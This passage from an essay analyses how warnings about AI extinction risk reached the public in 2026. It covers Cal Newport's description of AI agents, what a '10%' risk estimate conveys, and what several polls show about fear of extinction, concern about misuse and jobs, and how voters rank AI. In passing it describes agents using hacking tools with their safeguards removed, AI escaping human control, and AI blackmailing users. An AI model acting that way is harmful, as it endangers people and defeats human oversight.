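### A critic's translation

The computer scientist Cal Newport was angry about the warnings and gave a much more concrete account of the danger than Coxon or Hubinger did. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeats three steps:

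1. The program describes its goal and situation to a language model and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out whatever the model suggests.
3. It notes what happened and returns to the first step.

Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. Newport argues that the dangerous ones also have hacking tools, use models whose safeguards the agents' developers have removed, face few checks on what they can do, and run for hours or days without supervision. He compares building them to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He wants companies to stop developing this kind of agent, which he thinks would cost them almost nothing.

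A listener can picture this system, see how it might cause damage, and ask a lawmaker to restrict it. But Newport leaves out most of what Coxon and Hubinger fear. They worry about future systems that improve themselves and surpass people, so a ban on today's hacking agents would not satisfy them. It would satisfy Newport, who doesn't believe that agents of this kind can become superintelligent.

Newport also underestimates how much restrictions would cost AI companies. Agents sell partly because they can work for hours without supervision, as Shumer's did when it built his app. Restricting hacking tools would cost companies little, but restricting long unsupervised work would weaken a main selling point.

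His title shows another problem with warnings that aren't put in present, practical terms. Hubinger meant to confirm a colleague's account, but Newport took this as a company admitting that it was building a weapon it might not be able to control. Most listeners will want to know why anyone who believes this keeps working on AI, and they will have to guess unless the speaker explains the race to build it.

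### What "more than 10%" tells a listener

A listener can infer from Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" that he takes extinction seriously and probably doesn't think it the most likely outcome. But the phrase has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

Hubinger's 10% is a summary of his judgment, not a count of past cases. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure that way, because human extinction has never happened and could happen only once. Two people can also reach the same number for very different reasons.

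| | Companies build superintelligence | People then lose control of it | Everyone then dies | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |

Suppose a company announces that it has built superintelligence. Anna expected that, so her estimate stays at 10%, while Ben's rises to 50%. Before then, Ben has more reason to support a ban, because he thinks companies may well never build superintelligence. Anna thinks they certainly will, so she would rather put the effort into keeping it under control. A listener who hears only "10%" can't tell which of these views the speaker holds.

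People also use these numbers for different events, so they should not be listed as estimates of one risk. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg attaches the same range to an "AI-driven catastrophe". Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly". Lambert thinks that complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss but that attacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating.

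Axios offers lay listeners a comparison in which Boeing's head of safety says, before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The comparison explains why a number that researchers discuss routinely alarmed the public. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but it's hardly reassuring, since few passengers would board the plane on learning that the estimate was a guess.

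A speaker could convey more in words: "I think we'll probably survive the next ten years. But companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than we are, nobody knows how to control it, and I think there's at least a one-in-ten chance that it kills us all." A listener could then ask about each part.

### Polls after the warnings

Most US adults in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate.

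These answers add up to the 63% in the headlines. Common Dreams reported that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity, but a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid, and only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. The 17% who thought AI would almost certainly end humanity went much further than Hubinger had.

Three other polls that month pointed the same way:

- **CBS News**, 18 September: most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted development to slow down, not stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
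- **The Economist/YouGov**, 18–21 September: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
- **Quinnipiac**, published on 30 September: 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. These make up the 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll headline. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

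Asking about extinction in a poll presents it as a serious possibility, which may encourage people to treat it as one. In July, conservatives in the Engagious focus groups had heard executives' warnings at greater length and still treated the danger as conjecture. People may therefore tell a pollster that extinction is possible without finding any particular account of it believable.

About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can believe that an executive is sincerely afraid and still not want that executive to decide what to do about the risk.

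### What people thought before September

The warnings mostly reached people who were already worried. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central. In the same poll, 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% thought both likely.

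The 53% and 63% figures don't show that concern rose over the year, because the polls worded their questions differently. Someone who agreed with Hubinger that the chance was a little over 10% could call the risk "moderate" in the Politico poll, but would have to tell Yahoo/YouGov that extinction was unlikely. Wording can affect poll results more than a year of news does. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in June 2026 thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, though the number of worried Americans had almost certainly not halved since October.

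Entirely different questions can also produce the same percentage, as in three polls with a result of 63%. The first is from Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025).

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, 6–11 September 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users | 63% said yes |
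| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% said somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or greater |

Two pollsters repeated their own questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 and 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's March result and the change since April 2025.

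| Question | Earlier results | Latest result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity: liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity: conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life: all adults | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |

The Quinnipiac figures suggest that Americans' opinions of AI worsened well before Coxon resigned, and that the warnings did not worsen them further. Gallup and Bentley University also found before September that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. But someone could start to fear extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life.

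YouGov's comparison is closer to the subject, but it spans three years, and liberals could have become worried at any time in that period. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the title of its late-September poll, so the warnings may have had some effect. Measuring that effect would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September.

Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 but are now 17 points apart. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Extinction isn't yet a purely partisan issue, but campaigners can no longer assume that both sides will be equally receptive. Trump's dismissal of the warnings might widen the gap.

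Support for a slowdown also predated the warnings. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, and one from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow. After the warnings, 77% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted US companies to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% preferred a pause and 31% wanted development to continue.

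The latest national poll on the pace of AI, an AP-NORC survey published on 8 October, shows no sign of a lasting surge in concern. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll had put the figure at 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower figure doesn't prove that concern fell.

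### Extinction, misuse and jobs

Even after three weeks of news about warnings that AI could kill everyone, 52% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Coxon and Hubinger, however, were mainly warning about AI that nobody controls. A speaker who begins with misuse will find more people who agree, but will then have to explain why AI could be dangerous even if nobody misuses it.

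Job losses also worry more people than extinction does, as far as the polls allow a comparison. Nearly eight in ten adults in the Gallup and Bentley survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. In March, seven in ten had told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would cut jobs. But people who expect job losses don't necessarily rank them as the greater danger, since someone who thinks extinction is unlikely might still consider it far worse.

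### Agreement without priority

Before the warnings, people who thought AI would probably cause extinction rarely treated it as a political priority. In The Argument's June poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% who both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 gave AI priority, so believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to how people ranked the issue. The Argument's title says these voters "don't care", which is too strong, because a voter may care about AI and still put prices and health care first.

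Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, argued that such a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority. By the election on 3 November, Americans had heard about several break-ins and the most widely seen extinction warning yet, but hardly anyone in the New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue.

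Salience may still have risen from a very low level, since asking people for one issue usually produces lower figures than asking for two. To find out whether the September warnings made a difference, a pollster would have to repeat, word for word, The Argument's June question asking voters for their two most important issues.
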